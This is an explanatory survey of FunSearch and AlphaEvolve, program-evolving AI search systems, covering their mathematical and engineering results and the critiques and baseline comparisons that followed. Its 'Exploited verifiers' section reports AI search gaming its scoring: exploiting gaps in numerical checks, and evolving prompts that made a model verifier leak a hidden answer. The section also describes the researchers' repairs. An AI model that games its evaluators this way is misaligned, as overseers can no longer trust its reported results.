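The record did not improve the lower bound on the growth rate, since 512^(1/8) is only about 2.181. To improve that bound, the team searched for *admissible sets*, which are recipes for combining small cap sets into large ones. The kind they used contains strings of 0s, 1s and 2s that all have the same number of nonzero digits, with no two strings having them in the same set of positions. Any three of the strings must also have a position where their digits are (0, 1, 2), (0, 0, 1) or (0, 0, 2), in some order. With 12 digits, of which 7 are nonzero, there are 792 possible sets of positions. Three of five runs found an admissible set that uses all 792, which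 raised the lower bound from 2.2180 to 2.2184.

The researchers then read the winning function and noticed that it treated the twelve positions as four groups of three. Rotating the digits within a group left the priority unchanged, and the whole admissible set had the same symmetry. Romera-Paredes and colleagues report in their supplement that fewer than 1% of full-size sets have this symmetry, yet all three successful runs produced a set that did. They had FunSearch evolve the function further to make the pattern easier to see. This time, the score included a tiny penalty for every high-priority string that the greedy step rejected.

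The researchers then rewrote the skeleton to build only symmetric sets. For strings of 24 digits, this cut the number of candidates from about 282 billion to under 6 million. The search found a full set of 3,003 strings with 15 digits, which gives a bound of 2.2194, and then a partial set of 237,984 strings with 24 digits, which gives 2.2202. The paper calls this the largest improvement in twenty years, though it is tiny compared with the remaining gap to 2.756.

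The researchers also learned about the structure of the 512-member cap set from the function behind it. Because the skeleton adds vectors in order of priority, the set came out sorted, starting with 128 vectors that contain no zeros, then 256 with four nonzero digits and 128 with five. The code compared digits in mirrored positions, so the researchers counted how many of the three mirrored pairs matched. The first 128 vectors were exactly those with no zeros and at least two matching pairs. More rules of this kind gave a complete description of the set, which resembled the Hill cap, the classical 112-member set in dimension 6.

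Three years later, *Large caps in F₃⁹ and F₃¹¹* (Holden, 2026) explained the resemblance. Suppose a cap set with *s* members stays the same when one swaps 1s and 2s in two particular positions, and *c* of its members have zeros in both. Holden's "reflection lift" turns it into a cap set with 4(*s* + *c*) members and two more dimensions. For the Hill cap, *s* is 112 and *c* is 16, and the lift gives 512 vectors that match FunSearch's set after a linear change of coordinates. Someone who had thought of the lift could have written down this set, which is still the record in dimension 8, without any search. Applied to a classical set in dimension 7, the lift gives 1,104 vectors in dimension 9, beating the previous record of 1,082, which FunSearch had only equalled.

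The lower bound on the growth rate has risen since FunSearch. Zhai and colleagues, in *X-evolve* (2025), raised it to 2.2203 by the same route, and in September 2026 Naslund announced 2.22175. Lu (2026), in *A Constructive Lower Bound for the Growth Constant of Ternary Cap Sets*, then proved a bound above 2.2292, which improves on FunSearch's bound by about four times as much as FunSearch had improved on the previous one. Lu removed a requirement of earlier constructions that the small building blocks contain no lines. FunSearch could not have made that change by evolving a priority function, because its skeleton builds only admissible sets. Hametner and Tyrrell proved in *Beating Product Constructions for Linear Equations Over Finite Fields* (2026) that for every cap set, some higher dimension contains one with a better rate, so no single cap set can settle the growth rate.

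### Why search for programs

The 237,984 strings of the largest admissible set contain about 5.7 million digits, but a function of about twenty lines generates them. Changing one entry in a list of vectors affects only that vector and often invalidates the set by putting three vectors on a line, whereas changing one line of code can rearrange thousands of vectors at once, and the skeleton still guarantees a valid set. So every function that runs without error gets a usable score, and the search can easily reach regular sets, which are rare among all possible sets.

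In the supplement, the researchers compare this with a solver that works on the sets directly. They turned the search for full-size admissible sets into a list of yes-or-no constraints and ran 1,024 copies of a strong constraint solver, each for at least 50 hours. Without hints, the solver succeeded only with 9 digits, while FunSearch succeeded with up to 12. The solver reached 11 digits with constraints Tyrrell had worked out by hand, and FunSearch reached 15 with the symmetry its own output had suggested.

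The team also removed parts of the system one at a time and searched for the 3,003-string set, with five runs per version. The full system found it twice. A version that put one earlier function in each prompt instead of two found it once. Three other versions never found it: one had a single island, one had no skeleton to turn priorities into an ordering, and one had no evolution and kept using the starting prompt, which is best-of-n sampling. Five runs are few, and a version with the full system's 40% success rate would fail all five about 8% of the time. The average set sizes are better evidence, and they fell most without the skeleton or without evolution.

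Replacing Codey with StarCoder, an open model with 15 billion parameters, made the results slightly worse. None of its runs found the full set, but they found sets large enough to beat the old bound. Replacing the language model with random edits to the code made the results much worse. The researchers had tuned these edits so that they could in principle reproduce FunSearch's best functions, yet after more than 50 million programs, every run fell at least 240 strings short of the full set. In this comparison, the model helped by favoring edits that make plausible code. Two million samples with StarCoder would have cost an estimated $800 to $1,400.

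Romera-Paredes and colleagues suggest that FunSearch loosely favours solutions of low *Kolmogorov complexity*, meaning that a very short program can produce them. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, objects in *Using a large language model to generate program mutations* (2024) that a program of about 40 lines could find the largest cap set in any dimension by trying every possibility. That program would be nearly as short as FunSearch's but would take absurdly long to finish. Davis is right about Kolmogorov complexity, which ignores running time. A more modest explanation still holds, which is that FunSearch favours programs that are both short and fast. Its selection rule explicitly favours short functions, and its time limit rules out trying every possibility.

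### Davis's wider criticism

Davis mainly complains that people gave the language model too much credit. The model is given two functions and writes a third, millions of times, without being told what the functions are for. Davis argues that even a superhuman mathematician in its place would have no opportunity to use its abilities. Davis slightly overstates the case, since the starting function published in the supplement has a one-line description that mentions the cap set. But the prompt leaves out the skeleton and the scoring function, and Romera-Paredes and colleagues themselves believe that the model makes little use of the problem's context. The 512 vectors are a cap set, but they are poor evidence that the model understood any mathematics.

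Davis got figures for the best run on the 3,003-string set from a member of the team. The starting function gave 1,842 strings. After 840 calls to the model, the best function gave 2,535, and after 88,548 calls it gave 2,928. The last 75 strings took another 1.6 million calls, most of the run's total.

The two sides are close on scope. The paper says that FunSearch works best with a fast evaluator, a graded score and a skeleton with one isolated part to evolve, and it excludes theorem proving because nobody had a good way to score an unfinished proof. Davis suspects that "works best" should read "works at all". He adds that some function of the required form must also solve the problem, and that one can rarely know in advance whether such a function exists. He also asks which other problems the team tried. The paper doesn't say, so we can't infer from its successes how often the method fails.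 Davis considered FunSearch among the least promising uses of AI in mathematics, but DeepMind went on to build AlphaEvolve, which evolves whole program files.

He gives 99.99% of the credit for the symmetry to Jordan Ellenberg, a co-author and a leading expert on cap sets. The bound of 2.2202 depended on a person reading the code and redesigning the search. The 512-member set and the bound of 2.2184 came earlier, without this step, although people had written the skeletons for both.

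### Packing bins

In *online bin packing*, items of different sizes arrive one at a time, and each must go into a bin before the next one appears. The aim is to use as few bins as possible. *First fit* puts an item in the first bin with enough room, and *best fit* puts it in the fullest bin that can hold it. The skeleton places each item in the bin with the highest priority, and FunSearch evolved the function that assigns priorities, starting from best fit.

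The team tested the resulting programs on the standard sets OR1 to OR4, whose item sizes are spread evenly over a range, and on items with sizes drawn from a Weibull distribution, a lopsided bell curve common in models of real workloads. The table shows by what percentage the number of bins used exceeded a theoretical minimum.

| Test set | First fit | Best fit | FunSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| OR1 (120 items) | 6.42 | 5.81 | 5.30 |
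| OR4 (1,000 items) | 5.23 | 4.94 | 2.47 |
| Weibull, 5,000 items | 4.23 | 3.98 | 0.68 |
| Weibull, 100,000 items | 4.00 | 3.79 | 0.03 |

The advantage comes from avoiding useless gaps. In the OR sets, a bin holds 150 units and no item is smaller than 20, so a gap of 15 units will stay empty. Best fit creates such gaps whenever no smaller gap is possible. FunSearch's rule leaves a gap only if it is very small or large enough to hold another item.

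Independent tests confirm the gains on these kinds of items. *Data-Driven Discovery of Interpretable Kalman Filter Variants through Large Language Models* (2025) re-implements FunSearch with a different language model, and both the resulting rule and FunSearch's original beat best fit on all four OR sets. In *Beyond the Hype*, Sim, Renau and Hart (2025) tried the rules on 6,064 other instances from twelve collections. Best fit came first overall and FunSearch's best rule for the OR sets came second, but its Weibull rule came last on every collection, with an average excess almost twenty times that of best fit. The Weibull rule did badly even on Weibull items with different parameters. Tuning the numbers in the rules barely helped. The rules beat best fit only on the kind of items on which they evolved.

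Herrmann and Pallez (2025), in *An In-depth Study of LLM Contributions to the Bin Packing Problem*, questioned whether the rules contained any new idea. They could simplify the OR rule by reading it. If some bin would have at most 7 units left, the rule picks the tightest fit, and otherwise it picks the first bin that would have more than 21 left. They could not understand the Weibull rule from its code, because it subtracts from each bin's score the score of the bin before it. They worked out its behaviour only by experiment, and found a threshold of about 20 that is not in the program. The original paper's statement that its programs "tend to be interpretable" is therefore true of the OR rule but not the Weibull rule.

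Herrmann and Pallez then wrote a general rule with two adjustable numbers, one for the largest gap that counts as tight and one for the smallest gap worth leaving. Tuning it took minutes on a laptop. It beat FunSearch's rules on the distributions they were evolved for, by 0.71% on the evenly spread items and 0.12% on the Weibull items, and after retuning it also worked for other distributions. Tuning was this easy because they already had the right form for the rule, which they got by studying FunSearch's output. They concede that knowing a better rule existed may have helped them.

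Their objection to the phrase "mathematical discovery" is harder to answer. They found no earlier work on packing items from these particular distributions when the packer knows the distribution in advance, so FunSearch had beaten general-purpose rules on a special case that nobody seemed to have studied, rather than made progress on an established open problem. The cap set results do count as such progress, since mathematicians had worked on those records for decades.

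Later users have made reading and simplifying the programs a deliberate part of the method. *The Art of Being Difficult* (2026) used FunSearch to search for items that make best fit perform badly when they arrive in random order. The researchers reduced the repetitive evolved program to a simple pattern with bins of capacity *m*(*m* + 1), *m* items of size *m* + 1, and *m* + 1 items of size *m*. For *m* = 3, the bins have capacity 12, and there are three items of size 4 and four of size 3. Two bins are enough if each holds only one size. A bin that mixes the sizes can't be filled exactly, so a third bin is needed, and as *m* grows, best fit almost always mixes them.

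## AlphaEvolve: evolving whole programs against a score

FunSearch could change only one short function inside a skeleton that people had written. AlphaEvolve, its successor at Google DeepMind, can rewrite whole files of code. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes the system and its first results in mathematics and in Google's own software. Later in 2025, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and two colleagues, including the mathematician Terence Tao, tried it on 67 mathematical problems and reported both successes and failures in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*.

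### The loop

A user supplies a starting program and an evaluation function. Comments in the program mark the only blocks that AlphaEvolve may change. The starting program has to run, but it can be very bad. The evaluation function is the verifier, which runs a candidate program and returns one or more scores. The user can also add background, such as equations, advice or whole research papers.

For each new candidate, AlphaEvolve picks a parent program and a few other good programs from its database. It prompts a language model with these programs, their scores, the user's background material, and instructions for proposing changes. The model replies with edits, each of which quotes a piece of the parent program exactly and gives new code to replace it. A language model can also write some of the instructions, and the system evolves those in a separate database. In the 2025 experiments,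 a mixture of the fast Gemini 2.0 Flash and the stronger Gemini 2.0 Pro proposed the edits.

AlphaEvolve applies the edits and runs the resulting program. It can begin with easy tests and run those that need more compute only if the program does well. The program and its scores then go into the database, which keeps separate islands, as FunSearch did, and also tries to preserve different kinds of programs. Tracking several scores often helps even when the user cares about only one. Novikov and colleagues suspect that programs that do well by different measures work in different ways, so the model sees a wider range of ideas in its prompts.

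FunSearch took on the order of a million samples for its results, while AlphaEvolve typically needs thousands. One reason is that AlphaEvolve improves with better models, whereas FunSearch gained nothing from larger ones. Davis complained that FunSearch's model wasn't told what its functions were for; AlphaEvolve's prompt can explain the problem in full. AlphaEvolve can also use much more computation to evaluate each program, around 100 hours spread over many machines, while FunSearch suited evaluations of up to 20 minutes on one processor.

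Novikov and colleagues removed parts of AlphaEvolve one at a time and ran each version three times. On matrix multiplication, results got worse without background in the prompt, with only a small model, and when the system could change just one component of the program. They also got worse without evolution, meaning that every prompt contained the same starting program. Removing the background or the evolution hurt results similarly on a sphere-packing problem.

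### Search mode and generalizer mode

A call to a language model takes far longer than testing one arrangement of points. If each call yields a single arrangement, an ordinary optimisation program that tries millions of arrangements in the same time may find a better one. *Search mode* avoids this by evolving programs that search for arrangements. Each program receives the best arrangement found so far and a fixed time to improve it, such as 100 or 1,000 seconds. Its score is that of the best arrangement it finds.

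The "thousands of samples" therefore include only the programs that the language model writes. If 5,000 programs each try a million arrangements, they test five billion in total. Most of the massive sampling happens in ordinary code rather than in the language model, and each try takes almost no compute.

Early in a run, programs that make large, rough changes tend to score best. Later, programs that make fine adjustments tend to do better, so the final arrangement often comes from a chain of different programs, each starting from the previous one's result. People can rarely learn much from reading these programs, though they can study the arrangement.

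In *generalizer mode*, AlphaEvolve searches for a program that gives a good construction for every size, and scores each program by its average performance over many sizes. Georgiev and colleagues tried this on a problem from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. The task is to place rectangular tiles on an *n* × *n* grid so that every row and every column has exactly one uncovered square, using as few tiles as possible. A simple method needs 2*n* − 2 tiles, or 4,048 for a grid of side 2,025. When *n* is a perfect square, the minimum is *n* + 2√*n* − 3, or 2,112 for the same grid.

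The prompt showed the tilings that earlier programs had produced for small grids and encouraged the model to extend the pattern. This led to programs that were optimal for every perfect square, although the code of some showed no principle behind their success. The team had scored the programs only on perfect squares, and one such program was unreliable on other sizes. AlphaEvolve did nothing toward the harder half of the problem, which is proving that fewer tiles are impossible.

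The model sometimes wrote more general programs when it was shown solutions only for small sizes, because it was then more likely to propose a simple rule that also worked for large ones. Novikov and colleagues suspect that evolving a direct construction suits problems with symmetrical solutions, while search mode suits problems with irregular solutions.

### Four early results and what became of them

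The ordinary way to multiply two 2 × 2 matrices takes eight multiplications of numbers. In 1969, Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven. A 4 × 4 matrix is a 2 × 2 arrangement of 2 × 2 blocks, so applying Strassen's method twice takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications instead of 64. AlphaEvolve found a method that takes 48 for matrices of complex numbers. Earlier methods with fewer than 49 either work only in special number systems or can't be applied to blocks. AlphaEvolve's method can be applied to blocks, so the saving compounds as matrices get larger. For matrices of side 4,096, which is 4⁶, it takes (48/49)⁶ as many multiplications as Strassen's, or about 12% fewer.

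AlphaEvolve found this method indirectly, by evolving a program that searches for such methods. It started with a standard program that gradually adjusts the numbers in a proposed method to reduce the error, and evolved it through 15 successive changes. The evolved version adds random noise and favours numbers close to whole or half numbers. The evaluation rounds every entry to the nearest whole or half number so that it can check the method exactly. Each program's score depended on the fewest multiplications it reached and how often it reached that number from different random starts. In all, the search improved the record for 14 sizes of matrix.

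AlphaEvolve's method used complex arithmetic, a drawback because one complex multiplication takes at least three real ones. Within weeks, Dumas and Pernet (2025), in *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications*, found a change of coordinates that turns the method into one that uses only fractions. *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices* (2026) improves the numerical accuracy, still with 48 multiplications.

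The kissing number is the largest number of equal spheres that can touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping. It is 6 in two dimensions and 12 in three. In 11 dimensions the exact value is unknown, and AlphaEvolve raised the best lower bound from 592 to 593. If every sphere has radius 1, two of them overlap when their centres are less than 2 apart. AlphaEvolve scored each candidate by adding up how far each overlapping pair's distance fell short of 2. A total below about 10⁻²⁰ was small enough to prove that an arrangement with no overlaps exists nearby.

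This record lasted less than a year. *Harnessing the Collective Intelligence of AI Agents in the Wild* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) describes EinsteinArena, a website where AI agents from different owners work on the same problems and can see each other's best solutions. One agent posted an arrangement of 594 spheres that was nearly valid. Another reduced the overlaps to about 10⁻⁵⁰, noticed that certain products of the coordinates were almost whole numbers, and made them exactly whole, which produced a provably valid arrangement. The researchers then had agents extend it. The arrangements of 594 to 600 spheres shared 496 vectors, and this hint of a common structure led to an arrangement of 604, which Together AI, a company behind the site, dates to 11 April 2026. The table of records in *Improved kissing numbers in seventeen through twenty-one dimensions* (Cohn and Li, 2024), since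 updated, lists 604 as the lower bound and 868 as the upper. *Large-Scale Autonomous Discovery of Kissing Number Constructions* (2026) reports that another multi-agent system later found exact arrangements of 604 spheres. It also gives new lower bounds in nineteen dimensions.

Google's data centres supplied a version of online bin packing with two resources. Each job needs some processor time and some memory, and a machine that runs out of one can't use what it has left of the other. Let *c* be the share of a machine's free processor capacity that a job would take, and *m* the share of its free memory. The evolved rule sends the job to the machine with the highest value of

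−(*c* + *m* + *m*/*c* + *c*/*m*).

If a job would take half of each resource, the value is −3. If it would take 90% of the processor capacity and 10% of the memory, the value is about −10. The rule therefore avoids machines where one resource would run out and leave the other unusable. When the two shares are equal, it picks the emptier machine, which is the opposite of best fit. The researchers evolved the rule using a simulator that replayed past workloads, then tested it on more recent ones. After Google adopted it, the rule recovered an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources worldwide. In December 2025, Google Cloud said the saving was continuing.

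AlphaEvolve also sped up the training of Gemini, Google's family of language models. Computers multiply large matrices in blocks, and the best block size depends on the matrices and the chip. AlphaEvolve evolved a rule for choosing the block size, using half of a collection of real cases and keeping the other half for testing. With this rule, one important piece of code ran 23% faster on average than with the rule experts had written. This shortened Gemini's training time by 1%, a figure Google Cloud repeated in December 2025.

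In both engineering cases, a bad rule could waste resources but couldn't produce a wrong answer. Block sizes affect only speed, and the scheduler ranks only machines that can already run the job. AlphaEvolve also made the code for attention, a central operation in language models, 32% faster. Edits to that code could change its output, so during the search the system compared the edited code's output with the original's on random inputs. Human experts then confirmed that the final version was correct for every input.

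### Sixty-seven problems

Novikov and colleagues tested AlphaEvolve on more than 50 mathematical problems and reported that it matched the best known construction in about 75% of them and improved on it in about 20%. Georgiev and colleagues extended the list to 67 and described each attempt, but gave no overall tally. A count from their descriptions gives about 20 problems where AlphaEvolve found a construction better than any published one in at least one case, and about eight where it fell clearly short of a known result. On most of the others, it matched what was known, or looked for a counterexample to a conjecture and found none. These categories overlap because many problems come in several sizes, and AlphaEvolve did better on some sizes than on others.

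| Problem | Best before | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| Most points in a 64 × 64 grid with no three forming an isosceles triangle | 110 | 112 |
| The same in a 100 × 100 grid | 160 | 164 |
| Largest volume of a rigid "sofa" that can pass two turns in a 3D corridor | about 1.77 | at least 1.81 |
| Integer sets with many more sums than differences (an exponent) | 1.0598 | 1.1219 |
| Integer sets with many more differences than sums (an exponent) | 1.2715 | about 1.21 |
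| Longest sequence of +1s and −1s with discrepancy 2 | 1,160 | 380 |

The last problem asks for a sequence in which, for every step length *d*, the running total of every *d*th term stays between −2 and 2. AlphaEvolve reached only a third of the known maximum length, even after advice about what kind of sequence to try. On the exponent for differences, several hours of searching did not find a known construction that uses points in a very high-dimensional simplex.

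The mathematicians learned something about the problem from some of the experiments. They believed they had fully described which inequalities of a certain type hold for polynomials, and used AlphaEvolve to try to confirm it. The search showed that more inequalities might hold than they had thought, because they had overlooked a consequence of the requirement that the roots add up to zero. They proposed two new inequalities, and another mathematician later proved both. In another problem, the solutions for hundreds of cases resembled bell curves, which led Tao to a general theorem.

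Others have since broken many of AlphaEvolve's numerical records. AlphaEvolve raised one bound on sums and differences of integers from 1.1447 to 1.1584, and human mathematicians soon raised it to 1.1731. By May 2026, the agents on EinsteinArena had beaten nine of the thirteen AlphaEvolve scores that Bianchi and colleagues list, though three of the improvements were in the fifth decimal place or beyond.

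### Cheap models and many threads

Georgiev and colleagues measured the resources the search used on a problem about sums. The goal is to find a probability distribution on an interval of length 1/2 that keeps the highest density of the sum of two independent draws as low as possible. AlphaEvolve lowered the best known value from 1.5099 to 1.5032.

One experiment varied the number of threads, the parallel workers that each request and test programs, from 2 to 20. With 20 threads the search beat the published value much sooner than with 2, but it used more model calls in total. The threads share their best constructions, but each makes many of its calls before it can benefit from what the others have found.

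Next they compared a strong model with a cheap one that cost about 1/15 as much per unit of text read and 1/30 as much per unit written. The cheap model needed about twice as many calls, so if the calls were of similar length, its total cost was between a seventh and a fifteenth of the strong model's. Running the cheap model many times was the least expensive way to beat the published value, at a few dollars. The same trade-off between success rate and number of tries governs best-of-n sampling, and here the low price per try made up for the lower success rate.

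On the harder problem of Nikodym sets, however, which are related to the Kakeya sets described below, the cheap model never found the most elaborate constructions. A mixture of models sometimes did better than the strong model alone, and Georgiev and colleagues suggest that the cheap model's proposals, though worse on average, add variety.

### From a pattern to a checked proof

A *Kakeya set* is a set of points that contains a complete line in every direction, and the problem is to make one as small as possible. Here each point has three coordinates, which are whole numbers from 0 to *p* − 1 for some prime *p*, and arithmetic starts again from 0 after *p* − 1. The space has *p*³ points, and for large *p* the smallest Kakeya sets contain about a quarter of them.

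Georgiev and colleagues used generalizer mode and scored each program by the average relative size of its sets over many large primes. One of the resulting constructions works for every prime that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. Its size is at most

*p*³/4 + 7*p*²/8 − 1/8,

which for *p* = 5 is 53 of the 125 points. The best earlier bound had the same first two terms and an unspecified error that could grow in proportion to *p*, so the improvement is small.

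Testing a program on any number of primes can't prove it works for all of them. The team gave the program to Deep Think, a Google system for mathematical reasoning, which derived a formula for the size and wrote a proof in ordinary mathematical language. They compared the formula with the sizes of the actual sets for several primes. Then they used AlphaProof, which writes formal proofs, to turn the proof into one Lean could check.

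The whole chain worked only in three dimensions, where the proof was long but elementary and Lean's mathematical library contained everything it needed. In four dimensions, Deep Think's proof used elliptic curves, a more advanced subject, and AlphaProof could not formalise it. The proof also gave the size only approximately, so the researchers had no exact formula to compare with their data. They checked this proof by hand, and did the same in five dimensions.

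The four-dimensional construction matches a published one outside a three-dimensional slice of the space, apart from trivial changes of variable. The team had not given AlphaEvolve that publication, but it may have been in the language model's training data, so it is unclear how much of the construction the search found independently.

Another experiment shows why the proof was needed. AlphaEvolve looked for sets of numbers with few distinct sums and few distinct products. For primes around a billion, it found sets that seemed to beat the best known growth rate. The researchers analysed the construction and concluded that the advantage came from the modest size of the sets and would disappear as the primes grew.

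### Exploited verifiers

AlphaEvolve often achieved high scores without finding a real solution, which Georgiev and colleagues call the "cheating phenomenon". A typical cause is that the verifier checks a condition only at certain points when it should hold across a continuous range.

One problem was to find the lowest possible density of triangles in a large graph for every possible density of edges. A graph is a set of points, with edges joining some of the pairs. The density of edges is the share of pairs that are joined, and the density of triangles is the share of triples in which all three pairs are joined. Each candidate program returned 100 graphs. The evaluation plotted them by their two densities, joined neighbouring points with straight lines, and scored the program by the area under the line, with smaller areas scoring better. Soon the area was smaller than the area under the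 true curve of minimum triangle densities, which mathematicians had already proved.

The straight lines caused the problem. A graph with edge density 1/2 can have no triangles, and one with edge density 2/3 can have a triangle density as low as 2/9. Halfway between these two points, at edge density 7/12, the straight line gives a triangle density of 1/9, or about 0.111, but the true minimum is about 0.119 because the curve of minimum triangle density bulges upward between them. The evolved programs placed their graphs so that the lines cut off as much of these bulges as possible.

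The researchers repaired the verifier using the fact that removing edges never adds triangles, and adding edges raises triangle density by at most three times the increase in edge density. They therefore drew a horizontal line to the left of each plotted point and a line of slope 3 to its right, and counted the area below all of these lines. At edge density 7/12, the two graphs now give a bound of 2/9, which is far from the minimum but valid. Adding more graphs can bring the bound closer to the true curve, but never below it. With the new score, the search converged on the right answer.

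The first problem the researchers attempted involved integrals, which the evaluation estimated numerically from sampled values. AlphaEvolve could propose any function, and it always ended up with wildly irregular ones that got impossibly high scores because the estimates were inaccurate. In hindsight, the researchers would restrict it to functions made of a bounded number of flat steps, which would prevent this. In a problem about cylinders that all touch one another, rounding errors could make nearly parallel cylinders seem to meet very far away, so the verifier required every contact to lie inside a fixed cube.

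Verifiers that use language models had a different weakness. In one game, evolved programs had to identify a hidden mathematical function by sending a cheap model questions about it. The programs found phrasings that made the model reveal the function in its reply, and later versions only got faster at this. The team stopped the leak by accepting only "yes" or "no" as replies, but the model still answered many of the harder questions wrongly.

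Such errors do more harm in an evolutionary search than in best-of-n sampling, because a wrong candidate with a high score becomes a parent and the search then refines the exploit. A slower, stricter check is the obvious defence, but it reduces the number of candidates the search can test. For a problem in Fourier analysis, Georgiev and colleagues compared a fast verifier that used rounded decimals with a slower one that used exact fractions. EinsteinArena publishes its verifiers, and its organisers revise them when an agent exposes a flaw.

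### Which problems suit it

Georgiev and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve works best when the score improves smoothly as a candidate gets closer to a solution. For the touching cylinders, they got better results faster by measuring how far each pair was from touching and summing the squares than by counting the pairs that touched. With seven cylinders, the sum fell to about 10⁻²³ in two hours, close enough for known methods to turn the result into a proof. With eight, it never fell below 0.003, which suggests that seven is the maximum but doesn't prove it.

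The method also needs something to construct. AlphaEvolve can show that a kissing number is at least 593 by producing an arrangement of that many spheres, but it has no comparable way to show that 869 spheres won't fit. Some theoretical arguments do need a finite object. *AI as a research partner* (Nagda, Thakurta and Raghavan, 2025) used AlphaEvolve to find combinatorial structures that strengthen known results about how hard certain optimisation problems are to solve even approximately.

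Georgiev and colleagues judge that AlphaEvolve excels at finding constructions that were already within reach of current mathematics but that nobody had had time to find, because they require the right combination of standard ideas. They think it is probably the wrong tool for problems that need a new and deep idea. They suggest labelling problems on which it fails "AlphaEvolve-hard", as a rough measure of difficulty. The label would depend on the model and the user, since they also found that experts in a subject always got much better results than other users. In one case, just telling the system what size of construction was possible led to a far better one.

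They put the usual preparation time at no more than a few hours per problem. But *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people working with AlphaEvolve, reports that experts spent many months discovering which constraints and rewards would guide it to valid solutions. Many of the 67 problems came with a precise definition of success, whereas these experts had to work theirs out as they went. This difficulty matters more since July 2026, when Google opened AlphaEvolve to all its cloud customers for tasks such as designing chips and planning delivery networks (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026, *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud*).

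## Controlled comparisons: how much the search adds and how much people supply

AlphaEvolve's records could be due to its evolutionary loop, the language model, or the people who wrote the evaluation function and advised the model. A first step in separating these is to replace the loop with something much simpler while keeping the problem, model family and budget the same.

*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compares evolutionary search with two simpler methods on nine problems from Novikov and colleagues' AlphaEvolve paper. Google has not released AlphaEvolve's code, so the comparison uses ShinkaEvolve, an open system from Sakana AI, where Risi works. The first method, independent sampling, is best-of-n. It samples up to 2,000 programs from the model and keeps the best. The second, sequential sampling, generates 20 programs, shows the model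 three chosen at random from those that ran without errors, along with their scores, and generates 20 more. After ten rounds it starts again from nothing. It does not favour high-scoring programs, so it lacks the selection step that defines evolutionary search.

All three methods used Gemini 2.5 models, the same prompts with very little mathematical advice, and $20 per problem. The table gives six of the nine results alongside the best values known before AlphaEvolve.

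| Problem | Before AlphaEvolve | AlphaEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | Independent | Sequential |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Density of a sum (lower is better) | 1.5098 | 1.505 | 1.522 | 1.535 | 1.519 |
| Sums and differences of sets (higher) | 1.1447 | 1.1584 | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 |
| Uncertainty inequality (lower) | 0.3523 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |
| Heilbronn triangles, 11 points (higher) | 0.036 | 0.0365 | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 |
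| Kissing number, 11 dimensions (higher) | 592 | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |
| Packing 26 circles (higher) | 2.634 | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |

Independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine problems, and sequential sampling did so on six. Sequential sampling also matched or beat AlphaEvolve on four, but on the other five it fell short even of what mathematicians knew before AlphaEvolve. The clearest case is the kissing number, where the $20 methods found at most 438 spheres, although an arrangement of 592 was already known. Gideoni and colleagues note that models often write out the vectors from scratch instead of extending a known construction. AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget and more advice, and the comparison cannot show which of these took it to 593.

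Gideoni and colleagues conclude that, with enough money, all the methods would probably reach the same ceiling on each problem. That is plausible for problems like the uncertainty inequality, where several methods stopped at the same value. But on the kissing number, every $20 method stopped far below any ceiling, and their equal failure at $20 is weak evidence of what would happen at $20,000. The researchers also ran ShinkaEvolve only once per problem because of the expense.

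The pattern held outside mathematics. Both simple methods beat ShinkaEvolve on eight of ten tasks that required fast approximate solutions to hard optimisation problems. In another test, the systems designed procedures for combining several model calls to answer competition mathematics questions. Every search picked a procedure that did worse on new questions than a plain majority vote. Each candidate's score came from only 90 answers, so the search tended to pick a procedure that had scored well by luck. Retesting the top candidates on more answers largely fixed this problem.

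### The uncertainty inequality

One of the nine problems shows how much the formulation can matter. A function *f* has a Fourier transform, which describes *f* as a mixture of waves. *A*(*f*) is the distance from zero beyond which *f* is never negative. If *f* is symmetrical about zero, and neither *f* nor its transform is positive at zero, then the product of *A*(*f*) and the same distance for the transform cannot fall below some constant. Nobody knows the constant exactly, but the product for any function that meets these conditions is an upper bound on it. The task is to find such a function with a small product.

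The usual approach multiplies a bell curve by a polynomial. If the polynomial is a weighted sum of Hermite polynomials (a standard family) of degrees 0, 4, 8, 12 and so on, the function equals its own transform, so the product is *A*(*f*)². Mathematicians had used the first four terms and tuned the weights to get 0.3523. Requiring the function to be zero at zero fixes one of the four weights, and only the ratios of the other three matter, so there are effectively two numbers to choose. AlphaEvolve searched the same small space and got 0.3521. All three $20 methods did too, which is unsurprising with so few numbers to choose.

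Gideoni and colleagues then changed the formulation in two ways. They allowed eight terms instead of four, which raises the highest degree from 12 to 28 and lets the sum express many more functions. They also rescaled the polynomials. In the version AlphaEvolve used, the leading coefficient of a Hermite polynomial is 2 to the power of its degree, about 270 million at degree 28, which made calculations with the higher terms unstable. Rescaling keeps the same functions available but lets a search work with them. All three methods then reached 0.3482 on the same $20 budget. The new formulation lowered the bound about twenty times as much as searching within the old one had.

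Mathematicians had already published a better bound than 0.3482. They reached 0.32831 with a formulation that specifies the function's double roots, the points where it touches zero without crossing it. When Georgiev and colleagues gave AlphaEvolve this formulation, it matched the published bound using six double roots and improved on it using more.

| Form of the function | Who or what chose the numbers | Bound |
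|---|---|---|
| Four Hermite terms | Mathematicians | 0.3523 |
| Four Hermite terms | AlphaEvolve and the $20 methods | 0.3521 |
| Eight Hermite terms | The $20 methods | 0.3482 |
| Six double roots | AlphaEvolve | 0.32831 |
| Twelve double roots | AlphaEvolve | 0.32159 |

Unpublished work by Cohn, de Laat and Gonçalves reaches 0.3102. Its structure suggests that the best function may not be analytic, meaning that near some point no power series describes it. Every polynomial times a bell curve is analytic, so Georgiev and colleagues think further improvement may need yet another set-up.

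Gideoni and colleagues also made some search spaces smaller. When they limited the radius of each of the 26 circles to 0.1, all three methods ended at 2.514, down from about 2.64. Excluding the best solutions necessarily lowers the maximum score, so the drop is less informative than the fact that simple and elaborate searches reached the same maximum.

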